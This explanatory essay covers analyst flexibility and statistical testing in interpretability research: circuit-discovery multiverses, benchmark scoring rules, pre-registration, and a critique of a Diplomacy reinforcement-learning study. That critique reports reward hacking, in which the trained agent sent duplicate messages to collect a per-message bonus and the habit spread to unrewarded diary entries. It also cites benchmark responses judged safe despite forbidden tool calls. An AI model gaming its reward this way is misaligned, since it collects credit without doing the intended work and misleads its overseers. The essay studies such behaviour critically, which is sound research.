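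## How much does the result depend on the analyst's choices?

The choice of a null model is one of many decisions a researcher makes between collecting rollouts and stating a claim. A *specification* is one full set of these decisions, including the metric, threshold, prompts and ablation method. For the invented agent, a researcher could use any of three attribution methods, count or skip the steps where the feature is inactive, keep or drop the rollouts that crashed, and give equal weight to steps or to tasks. These choices alone give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications, all of them defensible, and a paper would normally report one.

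### How flexibility produces findings

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) set out to prove the impossible claim that listening to a song can make people younger. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song, then asked for their birth dates. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than those who heard the control song (p = 0.040). The experiment was real and the statistics were legitimate, but the write-up left out the choices that had produced the result.

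Simmons and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by simulating 15,000 studies for each of several situations. The simulated data contained no real effects, and each condition started with 20 observations.

| What the researcher is free to do | False positives at 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Use either of two related outcomes, or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
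| Adjust for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| All of these | 60.7% |

With a threshold of 0.01, the last figure is still 21.5%.

The simulated researcher tries every option and reports whichever gives a significant result. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that the problem also affects honest researchers who run a single test. A p-value is defined over repeated samples, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with different data.

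Suppose ten of the invented agent's tasks are long and ten are short. The researcher plots the results, sees a clearer effect in the long tasks, reasons that the feature must matter more when the agent has to plan, and tests only those tasks. If the effect had looked clearer in the short tasks, the researcher would have tested those instead and explained that the feature drives routine actions. Either way, the researcher computes only one p-value. But if the feature has no effect and the researcher always tests the half with the stronger result, the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. Corrections for multiple testing are hard to apply here because nobody has a list of the tests that other data would have prompted.

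One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study of men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth. An interaction between arm size and social status was not significant in the American sample when the researchers used the questionnaire from their Danish study. It became significant after they removed two unreliable questions. Removing unreliable questions may be sensible, but the decision depended on the data.

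Gelman and Loken add that the analyst's flexibility would matter much less with large effects, large samples and precise measurements. Collecting many rollouts provides only the large sample. This reduces sampling error, but two attribution methods that measure different things will still disagree however many rollouts are used.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

One way to measure the influence of these choices is to give many analysts the same data. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had 70 teams test the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans. No two teams used identical workflows, and their conclusions varied considerably, even among teams whose intermediate maps of brain activity were highly correlated.

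The teams agreed much more closely on the maps before thresholding than on the yes-or-no answers, yet *Go Figure*, an article on images in neuroscience, complains that most people cite the study only as evidence of disagreement. Two teams could have nearly the same statistic in a brain region and still report opposite results because their values fell on different sides of their thresholds. Analysts of neural networks can create the same kind of disagreement whenever they turn continuous scores into a circuit or a label.

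### 15,840 ways to look for one circuit

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used a grid of settings instead of teams. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. A circuit could serve as evidence of that logic, but it would be weak evidence if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would submit an incompatible one.

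The system was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete the sentences about Mary and John. Mahale took every setting from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score connections | 7 |
| Method of ablation, with the source of corrupted prompts where the method uses one | 22 |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 |
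| Threshold for its size | 3 |

The second row combines two choices. Five ablation methods can each use four sources, and two more methods use no corrupted prompts, for a total of 22 combinations. Multiplying the rows gives 18,480 specifications. One objective always crashed in the software library, which left 15,840.

Fixed code, published in advance, turned each circuit into a short statement. The main version recorded whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed. Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement, because in the other 8,279 no circuit met the threshold. This removed 0.3% of the specifications for one metric and 78% for another, so the first metric accounts for 52% of the remaining specifications instead of the planned 25%.

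Two randomly chosen specifications led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", covered 41.1% of specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", covered 28.5%. The disagreement rate follows directly from such shares:

1 − (0.411² + 0.285² + … ) = 0.732,

where the sum runs over all nine statements that occurred. Equally common statements would have given 88.9%.

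Categories can exaggerate disagreement, as they did with the brain scans, so Mahale tried ten other ways of treating size. Moving the boundaries between size classes left the rate between 70% and 77%, and dropping size from the statement lowered it to 57%. The circuits themselves also differed greatly, with the median pair sharing only 4% of its connections.

If all analysts used the same metric, 59.4% of pairs would still disagree, and standardizing any other single choice would leave the rate above 70%. Which choice matters most also depends on the outcome. The metric had the largest influence on the statement but explained only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size. Most of that variance came from the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts.

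Circuit size mattered more than any of the listed choices. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and removed size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still differed on which layers were responsible. This is above the 20% limit Mahale had set beforehand, but it averages two very different groups. All circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement. For equal-sized circuits of up to 2,000 connections, Mahale's figures for statements that include the size class imply a disagreement rate of about 45%.

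### Are these circuits better than random ones?

Mahale drew random circuits of the same sizes from the network's 32,491 connections and ran the same code on them. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits disagreed in 27.5% of pairs and the random ones in 42.3%. Pooling all sizes makes the discovered circuits look less consistent than the random ones (73.2% disagreement against 67.7%), because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every attention head and every other component, and so always gives the same statement.

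The advantage of discovered circuits over random ones comes from small circuits. Among circuits of 10 connections, 45% of discovered pairs and 73% of random pairs disagreed. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits agreed more often, but only because they covered nearly the whole network. Discovered circuits therefore carry information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to count on reaching the same conclusion.

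Differences between circuits matter less if the circuits are versions of one mechanism, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for their copying task. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same prompts right, and concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable. The pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, hardly more than their accuracies would produce by chance (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.015).

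The smallest circuits were right only about 51% of the time, which is too low for a comparison to show whether they share a mechanism. The largest circuits agreed on 92% of prompts and differed mainly in which few prompts they got wrong. A third of the surviving specifications produced circuits of just 10 connections, and a careful analyst would probably not report circuits that inaccurate. The headline figure of 73.2% may therefore overstate how often careful analysts would disagree.

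Mahale computes no p-value across specifications because they form a designed grid, not an independent sample. Adding five more seeds would double the number of specifications without adding a new model or task. For the same reason, the narrow 95% interval around 73.2% (72.5% to 73.8%) describes only this grid.

Formal inference over many specifications is possible, but the randomness has to come from the underlying units, such as tasks. With the invented agent, a researcher could randomly flip the signs of whole tasks' results, rerun all 24 specifications after each round of flips, and compare the original median with the medians from the flipped data. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops methods for combining dependent analyses and applies them to maps from 55 of the 70 brain-imaging teams. The methods assume that every analysis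 is correct, which would be hard to defend for circuits that are right 51% of the time.

The study covers one small model and one task. Larger models have more components, so disagreement might rise or fall. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but has not yet run it.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* examines one discovery method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Measuring each connection's effect exactly would require patching in its value from a corrupted prompt and rerunning the network, once per connection. EAP-IG is far faster because it approximates these effects using gradients averaged over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

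Even when computed exactly, a connection's effect varied a lot between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was typically about half the mean. With the simplest gradient approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but the researcher then keeps only the connections with the highest averages. When several connections have similar averages near the cut-off, a small change in the data can alter which ones appear in the circuit.

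The main experiment used three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B) and three tasks: the sentences about Mary and John, the greater-than task, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For each combination of model and task, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole search on each one. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

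| What changed | Average overlap | Inputs on which the circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from one dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling did more damage than new data because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits others, so the search runs on only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The last row is also not fully comparable, since the researchers did not paraphrase the verb task.

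Changing the settings had larger effects. On the greater-than task, the researchers ran seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the model on 19–20% of inputs, but their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 1 down to the 0.086 mentioned earlier. The researchers could not have chosen among these six by faithfulness alone. On the sentences about Mary and John, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work.

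The study tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap over at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 0.8. Reporting the average overlap is a good idea, but the threshold is much harder for small circuits to meet. Two circuits of six connections that share five have an overlap of 5/7, or 0.71, which is too low, while two circuits of 100 connections can differ in ten each and still exceed 0.8.

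### Scoring the same rollouts under different rules

Analysts also make choices after an agent has finished its runs. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular code repositories for training or evaluating agents, and found that none reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. They also listed 37 cases in which two conventions gave different success rates, costs or timings for comparable evidence.

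They then took published outputs and changed only the rule that turned them into a score.

| Benchmark | Change in the rule | Change in the result |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Code for running the tests | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Method of extracting the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Rule-based or model-based judge | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Missing solutions count as failures, or not at all | Gap between two agents falls from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
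| τ-bench (tasks with tools) | Judge the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points, and two models change places |
| MLE-Bench (data-science contests) | Success means beating the median or winning gold | 34.2% or 13.3% |

On SWE-bench Verified, one agent submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 problems and the other for only 4, so ignoring missing solutions helps the first agent more. It is reasonable either to ignore missing solutions or to count them as failures, but someone who needs a bug fixed would want the latter.

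The largest difference, 20.9 points on MLE-Bench, is the least troubling if papers state the rule, because beating the median and winning gold are different achievements. The τ-bench result is more worrying because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap ranks depending on the grader, which a reader who sees only "success rate" would not suspect. Masters and colleagues suggest that the risk grows as tasks become more complex. This seems plausible, though the rows also differ in how much the rule changed.

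Masters and colleagues propose a *rollout card*, a package that contains the full record of the runs, the rule behind each reported score, and a list of what that rule left out. Researchers can still choose a flattering metric, but others can apply their own rule to the same runs and see how much the choice mattered. They can also use the record to ask new questions. In published records from a safety benchmark, for example, Masters and colleagues found 4,855 responses whose text had been judged safe. In 1,002 of them, about 21%, the agent had nevertheless made a forbidden tool call.

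### Fixing the choices in advance

*Pre-registration* means fixing and publishing a hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data used to test the hypothesis. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that such experiments need it even more than psychology experiments do. The expense of recruiting people limits how many versions of an experiment a psychologist can try, but running another version with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies.

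As a demonstration, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 specifications, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the opposite effect. Some specifications varied the distance of the anchor or the subject of the question, which may change the strength of anchoring itself, so arbitrary choices may not explain the whole range. But a researcher could still make a fragile result look robust by reporting three carefully chosen models.

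Researchers using Vaccaro's template state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rules for refusals and unusable answers, and the main statistical test. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Testing fifteen prompts is fine, but readers should know about it because the final prompt may be the one that happened to give the expected pattern.

Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a sequence for interpretability called Predict–Intervene–Validate:

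1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the proposed mechanism, registers it, and only then generates the test data.
2. **Intervene.** The researcher changes the mechanism inside the network, with controls and with interventions of different strengths.
3. **Validate.** The researcher tests the claim under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. The mechanism concerned internal dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 newly trained networks, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they identified 92.0% of the true cases. All 393 interventions on the mechanism had the predicted effect, as did all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale. The failures are just as informative. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 missed their registered thresholds, so the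 procedure could reject an idea its author had thought worth testing. Testing 300 new networks also supports a claim about networks of this kind. Most researchers could not train 300 language models, but they could apply the same steps to one model and new tasks.

Failing to meet a fixed threshold can itself be useful. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, set numerical thresholds before its analysis so that nobody could quietly weaken a claim that missed one. It reports that three of its most useful results came from such failures.

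*Held-out confirmation* is less formal. After exploring some of the tasks, the researcher writes down one specification and runs it once on the held-out tasks. In the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, 60.7% of non-existent effects passed when the researcher used all four freedoms. If the researcher had then run a single fixed test of each passing effect on new data, only about 5% of them would have passed again, or about 3% of all the non-existent effects.

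### Trying all the choices

Pre-registration and held-out confirmation protect against false positives, but they don't show whether another reasonable choice would have produced a different result. For example, two analysts studying GPT-2 small could register different metrics and find different circuits, one in the early layers and one in the late layers, and each might confirm their finding on new prompts.

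A *multiverse analysis* deals with this by running all defensible specifications and reporting how the results vary. Mahale's study is one. Such analyses used to take a lot of work, but in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents run them for ten published papers in management, finance and economics, for tens of dollars per paper. One agent listed the possible choices, and another judged which were valid before anyone had seen a result. In the first of the ten papers, every valid specification gave an effect in the published direction, but the effect was significant in only 30% of them.

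The hard part is deciding which analyses belong in the multiverse, because some choices change the quantity being estimated. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock-market data. For the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, and 95% of the variance came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points.

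Researchers should therefore choose the estimand first and vary only the choices it doesn't determine. For example, some circuit metrics measure how well the circuit works alone, while others measure how much damage removing it does. A claim about one of these should not have to pass a test of the other. This would reduce the number of analyses in the multiverse, but it wouldn't make the results for circuits in GPT-2 small robust, because 59.4% of pairs disagreed even with the same metric.

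### Does exploratory work need a plan?

Interpretability researchers often don't know in advance what they are looking for. Mini and colleagues found the maze agent's 11 cheese channels by looking through 128 channels, and no registered plan could have named those 11. A plan can also commit a researcher to a poor analysis. Mahale had registered a comparison between how often the circuits' statements differ and how often their behaviour differs. The gap was 33 percentage points, above the registered minimum of 10. But when Mahale held circuit size fixed, the gap was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes. Mahale published both results because the registered one alone would have misled readers.

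Rubin (2025) also raises a philosophical objection, denying that pre-registration helps people evaluate how severe a test was. Rubin discusses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account, on which a hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A hypothesis can meet this standard even if nobody stated it beforehand. That seems right in principle, but in practice readers need to know which other analyses the researcher would have accepted, and a dated plan is often the only evidence of that.

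Researchers can still explore freely, as long as they label the result as exploratory. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory makes people too confident in it, even if no one meant to mislead. Vaccaro's template accordingly has researchers declare which analyses test a hypothesis and which aim to generate one.

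The label "exploratory" is more useful when the report also describes the search. Simmons and colleagues ask researchers to list every variable and condition and report results with and without any exclusions. For the invented feature, an exploratory report might say that it stood out among 20,000 features on 20 tasks, under 9 of the 24 specifications. A researcher who wants to drop the label can choose one specification, publish it, and then run it on new tasks.

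## What do these rules show about one study of 6,400 rollouts?

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Diplomacy and looked for changes in its behaviour over 6,400 games. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a major power, compete for territory. In the full version, they also negotiate and can betray one another. The study is a good test case because it includes results that count against its own method and enough numbers for a reader to redo some of the calculations.

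### From transcripts to hypotheses

The model, Qwen3-235B, improved in one training run but did not in another. Each run had 25 batches, with 8 groups of 16 games per batch. Games in a group used the same random seed for the other players. The training method, GRPO, reinforced what the model did in games that scored above their group's average. Most of the reward came from gaining supply centres, the places on the board that players fight over. Most messages to other players also earned a bonus of 0.02.

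The main analysis covers 900 games from the successful run, 6 from each of 6 groups in every batch. Yan and colleagues ran the transcripts through another model, Gemma 3, and recorded which of about 262,000 SAE features were active on the agent's own words. They did not examine the activations of the model that played. The features therefore serve as tags for text, and the findings are about what the agent wrote rather than the computation that produced it.

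For each feature and game, they combined the activations in four ways: whether the feature was active, and the maximum, mean and sum of its activations. They calculated two kinds of correlation between each of these and the training step, which gives 8 scores per feature. A language model labelled the high-scoring features, rated how interesting they were, and grouped similar ones into "Meta-Features". One covers royal titles and references to Napoleon.

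A second pipeline used language model summaries instead of features. One model summarised each game and then each batch, and another read 50 batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses. The two runs had 50 batches in total, so these hypotheses may partly describe the failed run.

The summary pipeline pointed to growing hostility towards Germany and fewer errors with the game's tools. The feature pipeline pointed to imperial role-play, ultimatums, messages in foreign languages, and moments where the agent corrected its own reasoning.

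### One run has one history

| Unit | Whole dataset | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 6,400 | 900 |
| Groups with the same seed for the other players | 400 | 150 |
| Batches | 50 | 25 |
| Training runs | 2 | 1 |

The 900 games are plenty to support the claim that imperial language became more common during this run, and keyword counts adjusted for text length also support it. A test of whether training on Diplomacy tends to produce imperial language would have to treat each training run as one observation, and the main analysis includes only one run.

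Each batch's model is the previous batch's model plus an update, and Yan and colleagues used no penalty for moving away from the original model, so an accidental habit could easily persist. Suppose the agent happened to write like Napoleon in a few early games that went well. Training would reinforce the style, later games would contain more of it, and the feature would correlate with the training step. Another run might have picked up a different style. We can't tell from the correlation in a single run whether other runs would also end in imperial language.

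Neuroscientists have encountered this problem in recordings that drift over a session. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates wandered at random and matched them with an unrelated simulated learning task. A standard analysis classified 42% of them as representing the value of an action, when slightly less than 10% would be expected by chance. It also detected 42% of simulated neurons that did represent such a value.

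False trends are at least as great a danger with 25 batches. If a feature's average activity followed a random walk from batch to batch, an ordinary test on the 25 averages would find a trend at p < 0.05 about three quarters of the time. Correcting for the number of scores tested wouldn't solve this. With 262,000 features and 8 scores each, or about 2.1 million scores, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.000000024, and roughly a fifth of random walks would still pass it. Real features probably drift less freely than a random walk, but one run isn't enough to measure how much less.

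*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* deals with drift by comparing some of its results with artificial sessions generated in the same way as the real ones. The nearest equivalent here would be more training runs.

Zero may also be the wrong baseline for a feature's trend. About 60% of the features rose over training, which could be because the agent wrote more in later games. Longer text raises a feature's sum and the chance that the feature is active at least once. Each feature's trend should therefore be compared with the typical feature's trend as well as with zero.

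Other studies suggest that how much a second run would differ depends on what one measures. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three runs of reinforcement learning on a 35-billion-parameter agent gave success rates with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point or less. *QLPO* (2026) reports three GRPO runs that agreed closely on accuracy (68.7% ± 0.5) but less well on response length (9,256 ± 1,076). *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) compared five separately trained agents in a game with hints and discards. The effects for common conventions varied by 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points, but the effect for one rare convention ranged from 13.9 to 44.8.

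If Diplomacy is similar, a second successful run would probably reach a similar score but might well have different stylistic quirks. Writing diplomatic messages in French or Italian seems more likely to be specific to one run than using the game's tools correctly.

### How 26 of 29 hypotheses passed

Yan and colleagues used the correlations only to rank candidates, then tested the resulting hypotheses separately. This is a sensible way to search 2.1 million scores, provided the later test is sound.

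In that test, a language model judge received two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five batches and one from the last five, and had to identify the later one. It did this once without help and once with a hypothesis, such as that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona. McNemar's test compared accuracy in the two conditions, using only pairs that the judge got right in one condition and wrong in the other. The hypothesis significantly improved accuracy for 26 of 29 Meta-Features (90%), 9 of 20 single features (45%) and 3 of 14 hypotheses from the summaries (21%).

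If a hypothesis predicted an increase, Yan and colleagues took the late excerpt from places where the feature was active and chose the other excerpt at random. A judge told to look for imperial language could therefore pick the excerpt that contained it and be right, even if such language had not become more common.

A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Let *e* and *l* be the shares of early and late excerpts that contain the behaviour. Suppose the judge always recognises it, and guesses when both excerpts contain it or neither does. The judge's accuracy is then

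- 1/2 + (l − e)/2, if both excerpts are random;
- 1 − e/2, if the late excerpt always contains the behaviour.

The second formula does not contain *l*, so the result says nothing about how common the behaviour became. Some invented shares make the difference plain:

| Share early | Share late | Accuracy, late excerpt selected | Accuracy, both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 99% | 54% |
| 2% | 2% | 99% | 50% |
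| 4% | 2% | 98% | 49% |

The hypothesis in the last row has the wrong direction and still passes easily. The three Meta-Features that Yan and colleagues give as examples improved accuracy by 44 to 53 percentage points. The selected design would produce about the same improvement for any recognisable behaviour that is rare in early games.

The high pass rate shows that the labels describe the features well enough for a judge to recognise them. Yan and colleagues also point out that three judge models hardly agreed with each other without a hypothesis (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.04, where 0 is chance) but agreed well when given one (0.61). This is a sign of a shared signal, as they argue, but the signal may only be that one excerpt contains the behaviour.

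Their appendix compares this design with one in which both excerpts are random.

| Hypotheses from | Gain, one excerpt selected | Gain, both random |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | +8.3 points | +8.3 points |
| Single features | +8.0 points | +7.0 points |

These averages support the study, because they suggest that single features carry some information about the stage of training in this run. By the first formula, a gain of 7 points would correspond to a behaviour that is 14 points more common in late excerpts. But the table has no row for Meta-Features, so there is no equivalent of the 26 of 29 figure for the fairer design. Yan and colleagues preferred the selected design partly because random excerpts require many more pairs, which is true when a behaviour is rare.

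Some of the p-values are also puzzling. Yan and colleagues used 50 pairs of excerpts, and report a 20-point gain with a p-value of 0.653 for one hypothesis from the summaries. With 50 pairs, an exact McNemar test of a 20-point gain can't give a p-value above 0.20. Either some tests used far fewer pairs or the p-values include a correction. If the number of pairs differed between the three sources, the differences among 90%, 45% and 21% would partly reflect statistical power.

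The pass rate also hardly changed when Yan and colleagues used other layers, other model sizes or summarised transcripts, or when they looked for features related to reward instead of training step. That could mean that the method is robust, or that the choice of excerpts produces most of the successes. Running the test on features that did not change over training, each labelled as increasing, would distinguish the two explanations.

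### What people could do with the hypotheses

Besides using language models, Yan and colleagues had 54 hypotheses rated by three developers of the Diplomacy environment, who didn't know which method had produced each one.

| Source | Helpful | Clear enough to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Meta-Features | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Grouping the features seems to help, though part of the advantage may come from filtering out uninteresting features first. The single features in this study were a random 20 of the 200 most correlated.

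The second user study tested whether the hypotheses are useful in practice, which few interpretability studies do. Thirty-two volunteers gave 277 answers to the kind of question the judge models were given, with and without a hypothesis. Accuracy was above the baseline for 7 of 12 Meta-Features and 1 of 6 hypotheses from the summaries. The best hypothesis was "Spheres of Sovereignty", about language such as "my territory", with 100% accuracy against a baseline of 48%. Accuracy was 0% with "Decreasing Tool Friction".

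Seven of 12 is close to what coin flips would give. Accuracy across all 18 hypotheses averaged about 48.5%, so overall they didn't help. The average was 57% for Meta-Features and about 32% for summaries. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that hypotheses which seem helpful can be counterproductive. They also suggest that short excerpts put the summaries at a disadvantage, since a behaviour such as early elimination develops over a whole game.

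The results for single hypotheses are very uncertain. If half of the answers came with a hypothesis, each hypothesis got about eight answers, and the standard error of its accuracy is about 18 percentage points. The standard deviation of accuracy across hypotheses is larger than that, about 29 points, so some of the differences may be real. But each hypothesis had only five pairs of excerpts, and answers about the same pair are not independent. If everyone gave the same answer to a given pair, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at least 22 points.

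Every gain in the appendix is also calculated by subtracting the same 48% baseline, although the study had collected baseline answers for each hypothesis's own pairs. A hypothesis with five easy pairs would therefore look helpful even if it didn't help. Subtracting each hypothesis's own baseline instead would need no new data.

### Twenty games or forty?

The study's most practical claim is that the hypotheses can improve an agent. Yan and colleagues added ten behaviours, each with three example messages or diary entries, to the prompt of an untrained model playing France. They describe 20 games, ten with the extra advice and ten without. The average score rose 14%, from 38.20 ± 2.24 to 43.65 ± 8.06, and they report t = 2.91 and p = 0.006.

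If the ± values are standard deviations, ten games per condition give

t = (43.65 − 38.20) / √(8.06²/10 + 2.24²/10) = 5.45 / 2.65 = 2.06,

and the p-value is about 0.054, or 0.065 with a test that allows for the unequal spread. With 20 games per condition, the denominator is 1.87 and t is 2.91, exactly as reported, with a p-value of 0.006. If the ± values were standard errors instead, t would be only 0.65.

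The reported test therefore fits 40 games, but the text describes 20. The appendix includes the prompt but not the number of games, so it doesn't settle which is right. Yan and colleagues may have run 20 games per condition and described them wrongly, or they may have entered the total number of games as the number per condition. The evidence is fairly good if they ran 20 games per condition, but borderline if they ran 20 in total.

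Even a statistically reliable difference would not show what caused it. The comparison agent got no extra advice, and almost any sound strategic advice might help. The examples came from games in the training run and mention particular moves, such as taking Burgundy. Two of the ten behaviours, a focus on Germany and calculated risk-taking, also closely match hypotheses from the summaries, although Yan and colleagues describe all ten as Meta-Features. They acknowledge that they tested the ten together. A third condition, with the same number of example messages chosen at random from late games, would show whether the hypotheses add anything.

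### A failing run and a duplicated diary

Yan and colleagues also trained a classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game came from. It became fairly accurate at batch 6 (an AUC above 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing), but the runs' rewards didn't diverge until batch 9. They conclude that features could reveal a failing run early.

A classifier could probably also learn to tell two successful runs apart, since any two runs drift in different directions. The single feature behind most of the signal is more convincing evidence. It is active when the agent correctly uses the tool that ends a phase of the game. The successful run learned to do this and the other didn't, which plausibly explains the difference in reward.

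It might not work as a warning in general. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that for some skills, training runs fall into two clusters, one successful and one not, depending on the random seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that such skills can appear suddenly and at random points in training. A future Diplomacy run might learn to end phases at batch 3 or batch 15, or fail for a different reason.

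The second finding is about reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Late in the successful run, the agent sent more and more duplicate messages, each of which could earn the bonus. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Simple text matching confirmed both increases. Yan and colleagues suggest that the rewarded habit had spread to a similar, unrewarded action.

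Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries both rose late in one run, so they would correlate whatever the reason. The agent may have become more repetitive in general, and Yan and colleagues report that corrupted text also increased. A first check could use the existing data to compare games within the same batch. If games with more duplicate messages also have more duplicate diary entries, the shared trend can't be the explanation. Showing that the bonus caused the duplicate diary entries would require training without the bonus.

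### The claims in order of strength

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one environment with few training runs and that causal relationships are largely untested. The table starts with the best-supported claim.

| Claim | Current support | Cheapest useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial language and duplicate messages increased during the successful run | Strong, since text matching agrees with the features | The same counts in the 2,300 games of that run outside the main analysis |
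| A tool-use feature separated the two runs before the rewards did | Strong for these runs, untested as a warning | Counts of the same tool call in the first ten batches of other runs |
| Experts prefer grouped features to single ones | Moderate, with three raters and an uneven filter | Ratings of single features that passed the same filter |
| The hypotheses improve an untrained agent | Suggestive, or better if there were 40 games | The score of every game, then about 20 new games per condition, including one with randomly chosen examples |
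| Some hypotheses help people recognise later text | Suggestive, with five pairs each | More pairs for the few best hypotheses |
| 90% of Meta-Features help distinguish early from late training | Weak, because the choice of excerpts could produce it | Judge tests with random excerpts, and with features that did not change |
| The message bonus led to duplicate diary entries | Weak, with two trends in one run | A comparison within batches, then a short run without the bonus, starting from a mid-training checkpoint |
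| Training on Diplomacy produces these behaviours in general | One run | A second successful run |

Only the last two rows clearly need new training, though the tool-use row would too if no other runs exist. Yan and colleagues put their training costs at about $30,000, so a second successful run would be expensive, but it could change which findings seem worth pursuing. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one additional training run showed that results varied more between seeds than they did with any change to the data or training recipe that the study tested.

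Yan and colleagues could test their trends on a second Diplomacy run without searching through 262,000 features again. They could check whether each of the 29 Meta-Features from the first run changes in the same direction in the second. If the original trends were accidents, about half would do so by chance. Even 26 matches would be weaker evidence than 26 independent successes, because features within a run tend to drift together.

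## Do the testing methods of other sciences fit interpretability?

The tests in the earlier sections come from fields that study people, animals and plots of land. A textbook test assumes that the data are a random sample from the population of interest, that the observations are independent, and that the test statistic has a known distribution when there is no effect. Data from neural networks meet some of these assumptions better than data from people do, but barely meet others.

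Random sampling works almost perfectly for rollouts. A language model picks its words with a random number generator, so 100 rollouts from one prompt are 100 independent draws, as long as the model and its settings stay the same. Random sampling is harder to apply to prompts, because researchers write them, take them from a benchmark or have a model generate them, and nobody can list the population they are meant to represent. Researchers also often study only one trained model, as with the maze agent and the Diplomacy player.

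Bogdan worries least about the third assumption. He thinks researchers can usually ignore a test's assumptions, apart from independence and the absence of extreme outliers. That is reasonable for averages over many tasks, which tend towards a normal distribution, but less safe for correlations between sparse scores. Suppose the attribution scores of two features are zero except on the same 10% of steps, where each score is +1 or −1 at random. The true correlation is zero, but only a tenth of the steps carry any information, so the real standard error is √10, or 3.2, times the usual one. An ordinary test would give a significant result about 54% of the time. Rank correlation, the usual fix, gives the same result here because ranking leaves the three values evenly spaced. Resampling whole tasks would avoid the problem.

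### Treating words as a fixed set

Long before language models, psychologists had the same problem with words that interpretability researchers have with prompts. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A test that accounts only for differences between people shows that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs. It doesn't show that nouns in general are faster to read, because another 20 nouns might be slower. In 1973 Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analyse studies of language and memory.

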